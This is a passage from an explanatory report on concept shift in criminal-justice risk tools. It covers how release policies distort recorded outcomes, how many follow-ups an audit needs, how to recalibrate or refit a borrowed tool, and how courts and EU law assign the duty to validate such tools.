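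This gave better accuracy than using the complete years alone, but it put too many reoffenders in the training data. If releases and reoffending had been steady, and all the later reoffenders were already known, the file would hold nine years of reoffenders and five years of everyone else, a Δ of 1.8. The true Δ would be lower, since some people hadn't reoffended yet. An agency that did the same would need to correct the scores before reading them as probabilities. Using such a file to check calibration could also make a sound tool seem to underpredict.

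### When a release policy looks like concept shift

Even after waiting for outcomes, an agency knows them only for people who were free to reoffend. A change in who gets released can therefore change the recorded link between predictors and outcomes, even if nobody's behaviour has changed.

Suppose 1,000 defendants have identical records. Judges can tell from the hearings that half of them have a 20% risk of rearrest if released, and the other half have a 60% risk. At first, judges release most of the lower-risk group and few of the higher-risk group. After a reform, they release everyone.

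| | Released from the 20% group | Released from the 60% group | Rearrested | Recorded rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the reform | 400 | 100 | 140 of 500 | 28% |
| After the reform | 500 | 500 | 400 of 1,000 | 40% |

A tool trained on the earlier records would give these defendants a score of 28%, and an auditor would later find a rate of 40%. Their average risk on release was 40% all along, although the gap would make it look as though they had become more dangerous.

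A new policy can also hide a real concept shift. If the true risks had fallen to 14% and 42% by the time of the reform, the recorded rate would have stayed at 28%. The tool would look perfectly calibrated in the audit, even though everyone's true risk had fallen by 30%.

The problem can affect groups unequally. *Bias in estimating predicting probabilities* notes that if detention varies by race, judges' decisions remove different kinds of people from each group's records.

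The simplest remedy is to assume that judges' decisions depend only on recorded facts and chance, so that released people represent detained people with the same records. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact estimates by also assuming that every kind of person has some chance of release. Both assumptions can fail in court. Judges see things that nobody writes down, and *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that a person arrested for murder in New Hampshire may not be eligible for release.

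Without that assumption, an agency can calculate a range for the average risk. Before the reform, 140 released people were rearrested and the outcomes of 500 detained people were unknown. The average risk could have been from 14%, if none of the detained people would have been rearrested, to 64%, if all of them would. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) develops narrower ranges by assuming a limit on how much the unrecorded facts could matter. For example, if the detained people's odds of rearrest were between one and three times those of the released people, the range would be 28% to 41%. This range includes the true 40% only because the assumed limit was high enough.

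Differences between judges can narrow the range without such a guess. In courts that assign cases roughly at random, strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge receives 1,000 defendants like those in the example and releases 900, of whom 340 are rearrested. The average risk must then be between 34% and 44%, and the same range applies to a stricter colleague's defendants. A prediction of 28% for all of them would be too low, whatever the release policy had been.

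*Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* (2025) uses this approach with New York City data to bound what the misconduct rate would be if judges released everyone. The approach works only if cases are assigned to judges almost at random and judges affect rearrest only through the decision to release. The second condition would fail if a judge also ordered stricter supervision. Where these conditions don't hold, an agency can at least restrict its comparison to charges for which nearly everyone was released both before and after the policy changed.

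### How many outcomes are enough?

Suppose a tool predicts a 30% reoffending rate for a subgroup, and the true local rate is 22%. For a single comparison between a predicted rate p₀ and a true rate p₁, the number of people an auditor must follow up is approximately

n = [1.96 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₀ − p₁)²

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, counting both directions, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With p₀ = 0.30 and p₁ = 0.22, the required sample is 243 people.

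That is manageable for a large city but not for a small group in a small county. The next table assumes that a county releases 300 people a year, 36 of them women, and that the tool predicts 30% in each case.

| True rate | People needed | Years of releases, everyone | Years of releases, women only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27% | 1,798 | 6.0 | 50 |
| 25% | 638 | 2.1 | 18 |
| 22% | 243 | 0.8 | 6.8 |
| 20% | 153 | 0.5 | 4.3 |
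| 15% | 64 | 0.2 | 1.8 |

Follow-up adds another two years. The county would need nearly nine years to detect the eight-point error among women, and the rate could change again by then. Archives can shorten the wait, but they can't add women to the county's recent records.

The figure of 243 also applies only if the auditor chose the group in advance and tested no others. Testing ten groups with a combined false-alarm rate of no more than 5% raises the number to 418 in each group. An auditor who doesn't know where the error is and searches 100 profiles with Bias Scan needs about 1,800 records from the affected subgroup to detect the same error. In a simulation for *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, researchers with 8,000 records from each setting detected a concept shift in one subgroup only 56% of the time.

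A small county should therefore be careful about reporting that it found no significant difference. If it followed up 50 women whose true reoffending rate was 22%, it would have only about a one in five chance of detecting that the rate differed from the tool's 30%. If 11 of the 50 reoffended, the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 13% to 35%, so the tool's 30% could be right or more than twice the true rate. Publishing the interval would show this uncertainty. Pooling data with neighbouring counties would narrow the interval, but only by assuming that women with the same records reoffend equally often in all of them.

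## Which repairs work, and when should outside records be dropped?

An agency can't repair concept shift without outcomes from its own setting. A few hundred are usually enough to correct the overall level of a borrowed tool's scores, but refitting the whole tool takes far more. Reweighting the outside records, the standard remedy for covariate shift, doesn't correct the risk those records show for each kind of person.

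### Reweighting the old records

Reweighting makes a training file resemble the target population. Each record gets the weight

w(x) = target P(x) / training P(x)

In county A, half the people have priors, and in county B 20% do. To adapt A's records to B, an analyst would give each person with priors a weight of 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 and everyone else a weight of 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6. If a simple tool trained on these records gave everybody the same score, that score would be 26%, the right average for B, instead of the 35% it would be without the weights.

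*A Semiparametric Efficient Approach To Label Shift Estimation and Quantification* (2022) explains that, under covariate shift, estimating the weights requires only the predictors from both settings. An agency can therefore reweight before outcomes arrive. But every kind of person in the target setting must also occur in the training file, since no weight can replace missing records. Unequal weights also reduce precision. With weights of 0.4 and 1.6, 1,000 of A's records estimate an average about as precisely as 735 unweighted ones.

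County C has the same mix of people as A, so every weight is 1 and the tool would learn the same wrong scores again. A different mix wouldn't help either, because everyone with priors would get the same weight. Half of them would still reoffend in the weighted file, and the tool would still give a score of 50% to people whose true risk is 30%.

Other methods prepare a model for shifts in advance. Wang and colleagues tested 45 methods in 90,000 configurations. Some of the methods used distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a model for the worst shift within a chosen range. These robust methods did no better than ordinary ones, and the type of model and its tuning mattered more than the range of shifts. *Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts* lists only a few fairness methods for concept shift, and all of them need data from the target setting.

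### Repairs that use local outcomes

Medical researchers have studied the updating of prediction models most closely. Their usual repairs, several of which *Dynamic models to predict health outcomes* defines, differ in how much they re-estimate:

| Repair | What it changes | What it can correct |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept update | Adds one number to everyone's log odds | A rise or fall in everyone's odds by the same factor |
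| Slope update | Also multiplies everyone's log odds by one number | Scores that are too spread out or too close together |
| Refitting | Re-estimates the weight of every predictor | Predictors that matter more or less than before |
| Rebuilding | Chooses predictors and their combinations afresh | New risk factors, or predictors that work differently in combination |

An intercept update works well in county C. Subtracting 0.84 from everyone's log odds changes the scores of 20% and 50% to 9.7% and 30.2%, close to the true risks of 10% and 30%.

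It fails when the predictors' weights differ between settings. Suppose a tool uses priors and age, but priors matter more where its builders trained it and youth matters more where a court uses it. The four groups in this table are the same size.

| | Borrowed score | True local risk | Intercept update | Slope update | Refitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 or over, no priors | 10% | 10% | 10% | 15% | 10% |
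| Under 25, no priors | 20% | 40% | 20% | 24% | 40% |
| 25 or over, priors | 40% | 20% | 40% | 38% | 20% |
| Under 25, priors | 60% | 60% | 60% | 52% | 60% |

The average score and the reoffending rate are both 32.5%, so the intercept update changes nothing. The slope update moves the scores closer together, which makes the two correct scores wrong. Neither update can rank young people without priors above older people with priors, because both keep the scores in their original order. Isotonic regression, a more flexible form of recalibration, can't reverse the order either.

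Predictors' weights do change in practice, as they did between the two Chicago cohorts. *External validation of models for predicting cumulative live birth* gives an example from fertility treatment. A slope update multiplied all the original weights by about 0.74. Refitting moved the weight for male infertility from −0.101 to 0.051, and the weight for injecting sperm directly into the egg from 0.216 to almost zero. No single multiplier could reverse the sign of the first weight and also bring the second close to zero. The reporting guideline *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* notes that researchers may have to re-estimate individual effects in such cases. The Dutch adjustment of OxRec did not re-estimate them.

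### How well updates work in medicine

The simplest repairs often bring most of the benefit. *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* updated a model for early pregnancies whose location is still unknown. It measured error with the Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes. For more recent patients, the score fell from 0.172 to 0.158 with recalibration, which updates the intercept and slope, and to 0.157 with refitting. For patients elsewhere, it fell from 0.286 to 0.267 with recalibration and 0.266 with refitting. Refining the formula and adding a new predictor, the hormone progesterone, reduced the scores further, to 0.150 for the more recent patients and 0.262 for those elsewhere. A formal testing procedure still selected refitting over recalibration for both groups, which shows that a statistically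 detectable change in the weights may hardly affect accuracy.

Refitting a model on few outcomes can do real harm. In *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021) predicted death within a year of lung transplant in American patients. They fitted a model to 2,853 patients from 2007 to 2009, then updated it every quarter from 2010 to 2015. Mortality fell from 17.8% to 13.2% between the two periods, although other research suggested that patients were getting older and sicker.

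Each quarter brought about 456 patients and 60 deaths. These are the results when the researchers used only the latest quarter for each update, and when they used the latest eight:

| | Brier score, one quarter | Brier score, eight quarters | Calibration slope, one quarter | Calibration slope, eight quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.118 | 0.118 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Intercept update | 0.113 | 0.113 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
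| Intercept and slope update | 0.113 | 0.113 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| Refit all 15 numbers | 0.118 | 0.113 | 0.02 | 0.76 |

The model refitted to a single quarter's data was no better than the model without any update. The refitted model's calibration slope was 0.02, which means that the differences it predicted between patients were almost all noise. Refitting to two years of data only matched the Brier score of recalibration.

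Frequent updating would probably work less well in practice than it did in the study by Schnellinger and colleagues. They tested each update on the next quarter's patients, but the update used one-year outcomes that doctors wouldn't have known by then.

*Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* concludes from earlier comparisons that the best repair depends on factors such as the size of the new sample and how common the outcome is.

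### Outside records or local ones?

An estimate of a group's risk can be wrong because the records come from a place with a different rate, or because there are too few of them. The typical error (the root mean square error) combines the two:

typical error = √(bias² + p(1 − p)/n)

Suppose the true local rate is 30%, and an outside source with 20,000 records shows 35%. Sampling error adds almost nothing to the bias, so the outside source's typical error is about 5 percentage points. A local sample has no bias, but its typical error is about 6.5 points with 50 records and about 3.2 with 200. Above about 84 records, the local sample has the smaller typical error.

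| Error of the outside source | Local records needed to beat it |
|---|---|
| 1 point | about 1,900 |
| 2 points | about 510 |
| 5 points | 84 |
| 10 points | 21 |

These numbers apply to estimating a single rate. Fitting a tool with 15 weights requires many more outcomes, as the transplant study found. Updating only the intercept requires fewer because it uses local outcomes only to estimate the level of risk and keeps the predictors' relative weights from the outside records.

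An agency could also mix the two sources, but simply pooling them achieves little. If it added 200 local records to the 20,000 outside ones, they would make up 1% of the file, and the error would still be about 5 points. The best mixture gives the local estimate a share of

bias² / (bias² + p(1 − p)/n)

With 50 local records, that share is 37% and the error falls to 4.0 points, lower than with either source alone. With 200, the share is 70% and the error is 2.7 points.

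Nobody knows the bias beforehand. If the agency assumed the outside source was off by 2 points when it was really off by 10, it would give its 200 local records a weight of only 28%. The combined estimate would have an error of about 7 points, more than twice that of the local records alone.

Bayesian updating also mixes old and new evidence. It starts from the old estimates and moves them further towards the new outcomes as more of those outcomes arrive. *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department* cites an analysis suggesting that Bayesian updating may improve accuracy more than other methods when the new sample is small.

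### Do other places' records help in practice?

In *The Data Addition Dilemma*, Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) found that adding intensive-care records from other American hospitals can make a model less accurate, both overall and for the worst-served group. This happens when the harm from distribution shift outweighs the benefit of a larger sample. They proposed adding records from hospitals whose data resemble the target hospital's.

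That advice was not reliable for individual groups of patients. In *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) studied 12 hospitals, adding 1,000 patients from another hospital to 1,000 of the target hospital's own. Neither the similarity of the records nor the number of added patients from a racial group reliably predicted whether that group would benefit. A better predictor was whether the added records brought the share of the group predicted to have the outcome closer to the share that actually had it. But an agency needs local outcomes to check this.

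The next table shows the average change in accuracy from the best and worst additional source, with and without recalibration by isotonic regression.

| | Best source | Best source, recalibrated | Worst source | Worst source, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White patients | +2.3% | +2.8% | −3.4% | +1.2% |
| Black patients | +4.2% | +3.4% | −4.1% | −5.9% |
| Other patients | +6.1% | +8.7% | −3.4% | −13.0% |

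Tan and colleagues conclude that recalibration improves the worst outcomes on average, but in their table it does so only for white patients. One likely reason is that they recalibrated on 200 patients from the same mixture of hospitals as the training data, so the correction fitted the mixture instead of the target hospital. Most of those 200 patients were also white.

Chance probably exaggerates the gap between best and worst. Each test used 400 patients, and in some hospitals fewer than 10% of patients were Black, so a few people could change a group's accuracy by several points.

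### How far back should the records go?

Older local records raise the same trade-off. Suppose a county releases 300 people a year, 36 of them women, and the reoffending rate, now about 30%, falls by one percentage point a year. Because reoffending is measured over two years, the newest usable records are two years old. The table gives the typical error of the estimated rate, in percentage points.

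| Years of records | Everyone | Women |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 8.0 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 6.2 |
| 4 | 4.2 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 7.1 | 7.4 |

Two years of records are best for the county as a whole and four for women, because there are fewer women and the extra records are worth using even though they are older. If the rate were stable, ten years would be better for both. This may partly explain why extra years of student records helped at some colleges and not at others.

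An agency can avoid a sharp cut-off by giving older records less weight. If the weight falls by 20% with each year of age, a record counts about half as much after three years. Unlike reweighting by predictors, this reduces the error from drift only because recent outcomes are closer to today's.

Software can also choose the window. *Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) used a detector that raises an alarm when a model's calibration worsens. The detector also returns the stretch of recent cases that reflects the model's current performance, and the update uses only those cases.

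### Correcting each group separately

A correction for the whole population can leave a group with the wrong scores. In the earlier two-group example, a score of 50% came to mean a 30% risk in group 2 but still meant a 50% risk in group 1. A single intercept update for everyone would change that score to about 41%, which is too low for group 1 and too high for group 2. Updating the intercept separately for each group would make both groups' scores almost exactly right.

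Davis and colleagues show that updating a model, a common correction, can have unpredictable effects. They trained models on 2013 records from American veterans' hospitals to predict readmission, death and pneumonia after surgery. The study covered about 1.74 million operations and followed the models for ten years, with and without updates. Updating the models for the whole population brought the accuracy gap between women and men back close to its original size for readmission, but did not change it for pneumonia.

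For pneumonia, updating the model also improved calibration more for men, who had about 90% of the operations, than for women. In later years, the calibration gap between men and women was larger than it would have been without updates. This isn't a good argument against updating, since the gap narrowed without updates only because predictions for men got worse.

Correcting each group separately requires enough outcomes from each group. By the earlier calculation, if one correction for all groups leaves a group's score off by 5 points, a separate estimate is more accurate only once that group has about 84 outcomes.

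Correcting scores by race also raises a legal objection. Two people with identical records would get different scores because one is Black and the other white. Barrainkua and colleagues define disparate treatment, the American term for direct discrimination, as intentionally treating someone adversely because of a characteristic such as race. A correction that lowers one group's exaggerated scores may be accurate and still face this objection, especially if it raises another group's scores. PATTERN has separate scales for men and women, but not for racial groups.

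Some methods aim to keep a model fair without a correction for each new setting. *Fairness Guarantees Under Demographic Shift*, by Giguere, Metevier and colleagues (2022), presents one called Shifty, which offers fairness guarantees that hold with high confidence when the shares of demographic groups change. Buchner, Schutte and colleagues, in *[Re] Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, set out to replicate the claim that Shifty does this without losing performance when it has enough training data. A 2026 comparison, *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, found that Shifty achieved low unfairness on the COMPAS data, but with an accuracy close to 50%, about as good as tossing a coin.

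The same paper trained its own method, STABLE, on census records from California and tested it in 11 other states. STABLE stayed closest to the chosen level of fairness in every state, and its accuracy was similar to or better than that of the other methods. But it is designed for changes in the demographic mix, not for concept shift.

### Training only on white defendants

The criminologist Richard Berk has proposed treating racial differences as a covariate shift. In *Improving Fairness in Criminal Justice Algorithmic Risk Assessments Using Conformal Prediction Sets*, Berk and Kuchibhotla (2021) trained a model only on white defendants, so that it scored Black defendants as if they were white. They then gave more weight to Black defendants whose records resembled those of white defendants. They used the 300,000 arraignments described earlier to predict whether a defendant would be arrested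 for a violent crime within 21 months of release.

| | White defendants | Black defendants | Black defendants, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted to be arrested for violence | 29% | 41% | 29% |
| False positive rate | 26% | 38% | 26% |
| Arrested for violence | 7.6% | 11.3% | 9.6% |

After weighting, the first two rows are almost equal, and Berk and Kuchibhotla see no remaining evidence of unfairness. However, the weights changed only the table and left every Black defendant's prediction the same, which is why the paper calls weighting at this stage "a diagnostic procedure not a remedy".

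If the groups differed only in their mix of predictors, weighting should have made their arrest rates equal too, but about half of the gap remained (last row, calculated from the paper's counts). Imperfect weighting may explain some of this, since it hardly changed the number of earlier violent arrests. But people with the same record in different groups may also have had different chances of arrest, which would be a concept shift.

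Berk and Kuchibhotla call equal chances of arrest "implausible". They defend the method as a projection into a fair world, where police treat people with the same record alike, and accept that it may underestimate Black defendants' risk of arrest in the real world. This defence is strongest if unequal policing causes the racial gap in arrests, but there is some evidence against that for violent crime. Fogliato and colleagues found that police generally arrested white offenders at a higher rate than Black offenders for assault and robbery, although the data came from other places.

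The paper's second step gives each defendant a set of plausible outcomes instead of a single prediction. Berk and Kuchibhotla say the set contains the true outcome 95% of the time. In a random sample of 15 Black defendants, eight received the set "arrest or no arrest", which reflects the uncertainty but is little help to a judge. Weighting barely changed the thresholds for these sets. The guarantee for weighted sets also assumes that P(Y|X) is the same for both groups, which Berk and Kuchibhotla call implausible.

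Berk and Kuchibhotla reject separate models for Black and white defendants partly because treating the groups differently is "legally suspect". Their own method still selects training data by race, and they acknowledge that it leaves legal issues to resolve.

### When to leave outside records out

Outside records are a poor basis for a tool if they measure a different outcome from the one it predicts. A file of every missed court date can't be used to predict who will receive a bench warrant unless local outcomes confirm that the same predictors matter for both. Outside records also can't support scores for groups they don't include. For example, a file that covers only prisoners can't support scores for suspects without convictions.

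An agency should drop outside records once it has enough local outcomes to estimate every weight in its tool with less error than those records would introduce. It may have to drop them sooner if important predictors work in the opposite direction locally, because a recalibrated tool keeps the relative weights from the outside records.

The most direct test is to hold back some local outcomes and build the tool twice, with and without the outside records. If adding the outside records makes predictions for the held-back cases worse, the agency should drop the outside records. The agency needs to repeat the comparison for each group, because a source can improve predictions for most people while making them worse for a few. At one hospital that Tan and colleagues studied, adding records from any other hospital improved accuracy overall and for white and Black patients, but generally reduced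 it for everyone else.

An agency with no local outcomes can't run this test or recalibrate. The scores it derives from its 20,000 outside records might be off by one percentage point or by twenty, so it has no good reason to read them as probabilities, which a detention rule with a 40% cut-off requires it to do.

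## Who must show that a borrowed or ageing tool is fit for use?

The answer depends on the country. In Wisconsin, a court may use a tool that nobody has validated locally, as long as the judge receives a warning. Canada's prison service must investigate once there is good reason to doubt that a tool works for a group of prisoners. In the European Union, the providers of many risk tools will have to show from December 2027 that their data suit the place of use, but lawyers disagree about which tools the rules cover. None of these rules sets a maximum error for the scores.

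### A warning to the judge

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered whether a judge could look at COMPAS scores when sentencing Eric Loomis. Loomis argued that using them violated his right to due process, partly because the company behind COMPAS keeps its formula secret. The court ruled that judges may consider the scores but may not use them to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The scores also can't be the deciding factor in whether someone can safely stay in the community.

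The court also required written warnings whenever COMPAS scores appear in a presentence report, the background report a judge receives before sentencing. One warning must state that COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, that nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin, and that such tools need constant monitoring and "re-norming" as populations change. The court expected this warning to change if someone carried out a Wisconsin study.

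A judge can't do much with the warning, because without a local study nobody knows how large the error is or whether the scores are too high or too low.

Defendants are also poorly placed to prove an error. The court pointed out that Loomis could check the answers on the COMPAS form and argue that other facts contradicted the scores. That helps if the form is wrong, but under concept shift the form can be right and the error shows only in the outcomes of many similar people. *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2021 case in which a federal court in New York let an expert inspect the data behind COMPAS under strict confidentiality. Such access helps a challenger, but the training data alone can't show how people reoffend locally.

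Re-norming wouldn't correct a concept shift either. COMPAS ranks each person's score against a reference group, and re-norming replaces that group with a more suitable one. This requires people's scores but not their outcomes. Counties A and C have the same mix of people, so if C re-normed A's tool on its own defendants, everyone would keep the same rank even though reoffending is much lower in C.

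Even the validation studies that the court discussed may not settle the matter. A 2007 review for California's prison system found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending among the state's prisoners. In a more favourable 2010 study, the general recidivism scale reached an AUC of 0.70, which the court described as the conventional standard, but the violence scale did not. AUC measures how well a tool ranks people by risk, so a tool can reach 0.70 while overstating everyone's risk.

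### A duty to investigate

The Supreme Court of Canada's *Ewert v. Canada* (2018) put more of the burden on the agency. Jeffrey Ewert, who is Métis (one of Canada's Indigenous peoples) and serving two life sentences, challenged five psychological and risk assessment tools. One was the Static-99, the forerunner of the STATIC-99R used in the Netherlands. The tools' developers had built and tested them mostly on non-Indigenous people. The prison service had considered results from some of them when deciding his security level, parole recommendation and requests for temporary absence.

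Canadian law requires the service to take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that its information about offenders is as accurate as possible. The trial judge found that the service had known since 2000 of concerns about using these tools for Indigenous prisoners but had done no research into those concerns. It had studied other tools and had stopped using them for Indigenous prisoners. The Supreme Court held, by seven votes to two, that the service had breached its duty.

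Ewert had to prove that the service had failed to take reasonable steps, but not that the scores were wrong. The Federal Court of Appeal had required proof that the tools gave, or were likely to give, false results. Ewert could hardly have met that test, because his own expert, the psychologist Stephen Hart, thought the tools probably worked differently for Indigenous people to some degree but could not say whether the effect was trivial or profound. Finding out requires outcome records for many Indigenous prisoners, which a prison service can collect far more easily than a prisoner can. Under the appeal court's test, a service could have protected itself by not studying whether its tools worked for them.

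A plain-language summary of the Supreme Court of Canada's judgment in *Ewert v. Canada (Correctional Service)* (2018), written by the court's staff, puts the duty more strongly, saying that prison authorities "must show" that the tools work for Indigenous inmates. The judgment itself requires the prison service to do research if it wants to keep using the tools. Depending on the results, the service may then have to qualify or modify its use of them for Indigenous inmates, or stop it altogether.

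The judgment contains two ideas of accuracy, and only the second would cover concept shift. The government had argued that a risk score can't be accurate or inaccurate and can only predict more or less strongly. The court replied that, even so, the service should rely on scores that predict strongly, which is a matter of how well they rank people by risk. It also said that results are accurate if they correspond to the person's actual risk of reoffending, which is close to calibration. A study that reported only an AUC might satisfy the first idea but would not test the second.

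The two dissenting judges thought the law required only that the service keep accurate records of the test scores. On that reading, a correctly recorded score would satisfy the law even if it overstated the person's risk by a factor of two.

Ewert's constitutional claims failed, partly because there was no evidence that the tools overestimated Indigenous prisoners' risk. The court only declared that the service had broken the law, whereas the trial judge had intended to bar the tools for Indigenous prisoners until a study confirmed their reliability. The duty comes from a Canadian prison statute, so courts elsewhere don't have to follow the ruling.

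### What "validated" means in state law

Several American states require some evidence about risk tools. The first two rules in this table come from the Wisconsin court's survey of state laws as they stood in 2016, and the other two from Nguyen and colleagues. The last column shows whether each rule would expose the wrong scores in county C, where the borrowed tool gives people with priors a score of 50% but only 30% of them reoffend.

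| State | Requirement | Would it expose the error in county C? |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio | The corrections department must select a single "validated" tool | Not if a validation in county A counts |
| Idaho | Many presentence reports must give current reoffending rates for low, moderate and high risk | Yes, if the rates are local |
| California | Published information must include the tool's accuracy by gender, race and type of offence | Only if "accuracy" includes calibration |
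| Illinois | The statewide tool must not discriminate by race, gender, education, socio-economic status or neighbourhood | Not if everyone's score is equally wrong |

A tool can be called "validated" even if it was tested in another place or twenty years ago. Federal law is stricter about timing and requires a review of PATTERN every year.

It is also unclear which groups an agency has to check. A report that gives accuracy separately by gender and by race could miss an error that affects only white women, as in the COMPAS experiment with altered records. Whether a tool violates a ban on discrimination also depends on how discrimination is defined. An Illinois court could object to a tool whose scores were right for every group if it judged fairness by false positive rates, but not if it judged fairness by calibration.

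Correcting a group's scores may create a different legal problem. The Wisconsin court approved of COMPAS taking gender into account because this makes the scores more accurate for both men and women, although Loomis had not made an equal protection claim. New Jersey prohibits recommendations for pretrial release that discriminate by gender, so a separate correction for women that Wisconsin might welcome could be challenged there.

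### The European rules

The EU's AI Act puts most of the duty on a tool's provider, usually its developer. The Act's list of high-risk systems includes those that law enforcement authorities use to assess a person's risk of offending or reoffending. For high-risk systems, Article 10 of the 2024 text requires training, validation and testing data to take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which the system is meant to be used, as far as its purpose requires.

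This comes closer to addressing concept shift than the American rules do, but a provider could try to meet it by reweighting Swedish records until their mix of ages and convictions matched that of Dutch offenders, which would leave any difference in P(Y|X) uncorrected. It could instead test the tool against Dutch outcomes, which would reveal the difference. Article 10 also doesn't mention time in its list of settings, so a regulator would have to treat the age of the data as part of the context. The Act's duty to monitor systems after release may matter more for ageing tools.

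Technical standards should eventually make such duties more concrete, because the Act presumes that a high-risk system complies if it meets them. But the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. By then, they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

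This delay is one reason the EU postponed the high-risk rules. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* of 8 July 2026 amended the Act, moving the start date of the rules for reoffending tools from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The 2024 text also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make systems already in use comply.

Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned the use of AI systems to predict solely from profiling or personality traits that a person will commit a crime. The ban applies however accurate the predictions are, so it isn't a remedy for concept shift. It matters here mainly because it makes human judgement a legal requirement. *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?* ("What falls under the AI Act?") (Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues, 2026) says that OxRec would be prohibited if no human were involved in the assessment.

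### Is a scoring formula an AI system?

All these duties apply only to an "AI system", which the Act defines partly by its ability to infer from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions. The Dutch Inspectorate of Justice and Security, which found the errors in OxRec's software, concluded that OxRec meets the definition. It reasoned that the developers had trained OxRec on prisoners with known outcomes, as in supervised machine learning. It decided that STATIC-99R, STABLE-2007 and ACUTE-2007 are not AI systems because people devised their scoring rules.

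Bijlsma and colleagues find the argument about OxRec plausible but not conclusive. OxRec doesn't learn during use, but the Act doesn't require that. Its method, Cox regression, dates from the 1970s, and the developers chose the predictors and the form of the equation in advance, so only the weights come from the data. A court could decide that this is ordinary statistics. But the same is true of naive Bayes, which is common in spam filters and which computer scientists routinely call machine learning. The European Commission's guidelines support a broad reading, but they aren't binding, so the EU's Court of Justice will have to decide.

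The article is more critical of the distinction between OxRec and the other three tools. The Act exempts systems that follow rules set only by people, but this exemption seems to be for simple operations such as sorting a customer database. The three tools also rest on statistical research. If they count as AI, however, so might many formulas used in schools, banks and hospitals, which legislators probably didn't intend. A tool that staff complete on paper would fall outside the Act in any case, since it covers only machine-based systems.

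The Inspectorate's distinction between tools is the wrong one for concept shift. A points scale based on North American offenders can be as wrong about Dutch offenders as a regression formula can. Yet under the Inspectorate's reading, only OxRec would have to meet Article 10, and it is the one tool whose developers adjusted it to Dutch outcomes.

### The case against predictive tools as a class

Some critics would go beyond rules for individual tools. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) examine systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and base decisions about that person on the prediction. They drew 47 examples from 387 articles, reports and web pages, and studied eight in detail, including COMPAS. They looked for seven flaws, including distribution shift, a general term that covers both covariate shift and concept shift. They found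 at least partial evidence of every flaw in each of the eight systems.

They conclude that such systems are "presumptively illegitimate", meaning that developers and the agencies that use their tools should have to justify them before deployment, instead of leaving critics to prove harm afterwards. The need for justification is strongest when a public body imposes a severe burden on people who have no alternative, as a court does when it detains someone before trial.

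Their most striking example of distribution shift is the PSA. Its training data cover 1.5 million cases from about 300 jurisdictions, yet violent recidivism in some places that use it is less than a tenth as common as in those data. A low overall rate doesn't prove concept shift, as the example of county B showed. But a tenfold gap is hard to explain by the mix of people alone, unless nearly everyone in those places belongs to the tool's lowest-risk groups. Differences in follow-up or in the definition of violence could also contribute.

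Wang and colleagues also argue that technical fixes can't remove any of the seven flaws, which is too strong a claim for distribution shift. OxRec's developers measured a large shift and corrected the tool's average prediction before Dutch officers used it, and hospitals have improved their models with a few hundred local outcomes. A better argument is that such repairs take local data, staff and years of follow-up, which removes much of the saving that made a borrowed tool attractive. That is a good reason to require local evidence, but it doesn't show that a tool with such evidence is illegitimate.

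### Are judges any better?

Defenders of risk tools reply that judges, too, have expectations formed in other times and places. A judge who learned the job in Chicago in the 1990s may overestimate reoffending among today's 19-year-olds for the same reason that a model trained on the older cohort did. In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin court made the related point that judges and officials had often relied on intuition or standard practice to decide on treatment and supervision.

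Wang and colleagues can't dismiss this comparison, because they accept that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative also does serious harm. As alternatives, they suggest fixed rules, reforms that make prediction less necessary, and lotteries, though they doubt that lotteries suit bail. Fixed rules can also suffer from concept shift. If county C detained everyone with priors because half of such people reoffend in county A, it would make the same mistake as a model trained on county A's records.

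The evidence that tools predict better than people is also mixed. Wang and colleagues cite a study by Dressel and Farid in which COMPAS was no more accurate than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice. The participants weren't judges, and the comparison doesn't show whether people or tools would predict more accurately in a new place. A simple model with two predictors did nearly as well as COMPAS, which had access to 137. If two predictors are nearly enough, a county could build its own tool from far fewer outcomes and would have less need to borrow one.

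The best argument for using such a tool is that its errors can be measured and corrected. A 50% risk estimate can be checked against what happened, whereas judges rarely state a probability. Correcting the formula also corrects every later score. Until someone corrects it, though, the formula repeats the same error for everyone with the same characteristics, while different judges' errors may partly cancel out.

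In practice, agencies often don't measure the errors. Canada's prison service did no research on Ewert's tools for over a decade after it learned of the concerns, and the Dutch probation services never validated OxRec again after introducing it. Wang and colleagues give a medical example. In 2017, the health software company Epic released a tool for predicting sepsis and claimed an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. A 2021 study found an AUC of 0.63, and after critical news reports Epic stopped selling the one-size-fits-all version. This example supports both sides, because researchers could show how poor the tool was, but only after four years of use. These cases support making agencies produce evidence, since it does a defendant little good that an error can be measured if nobody measures it.

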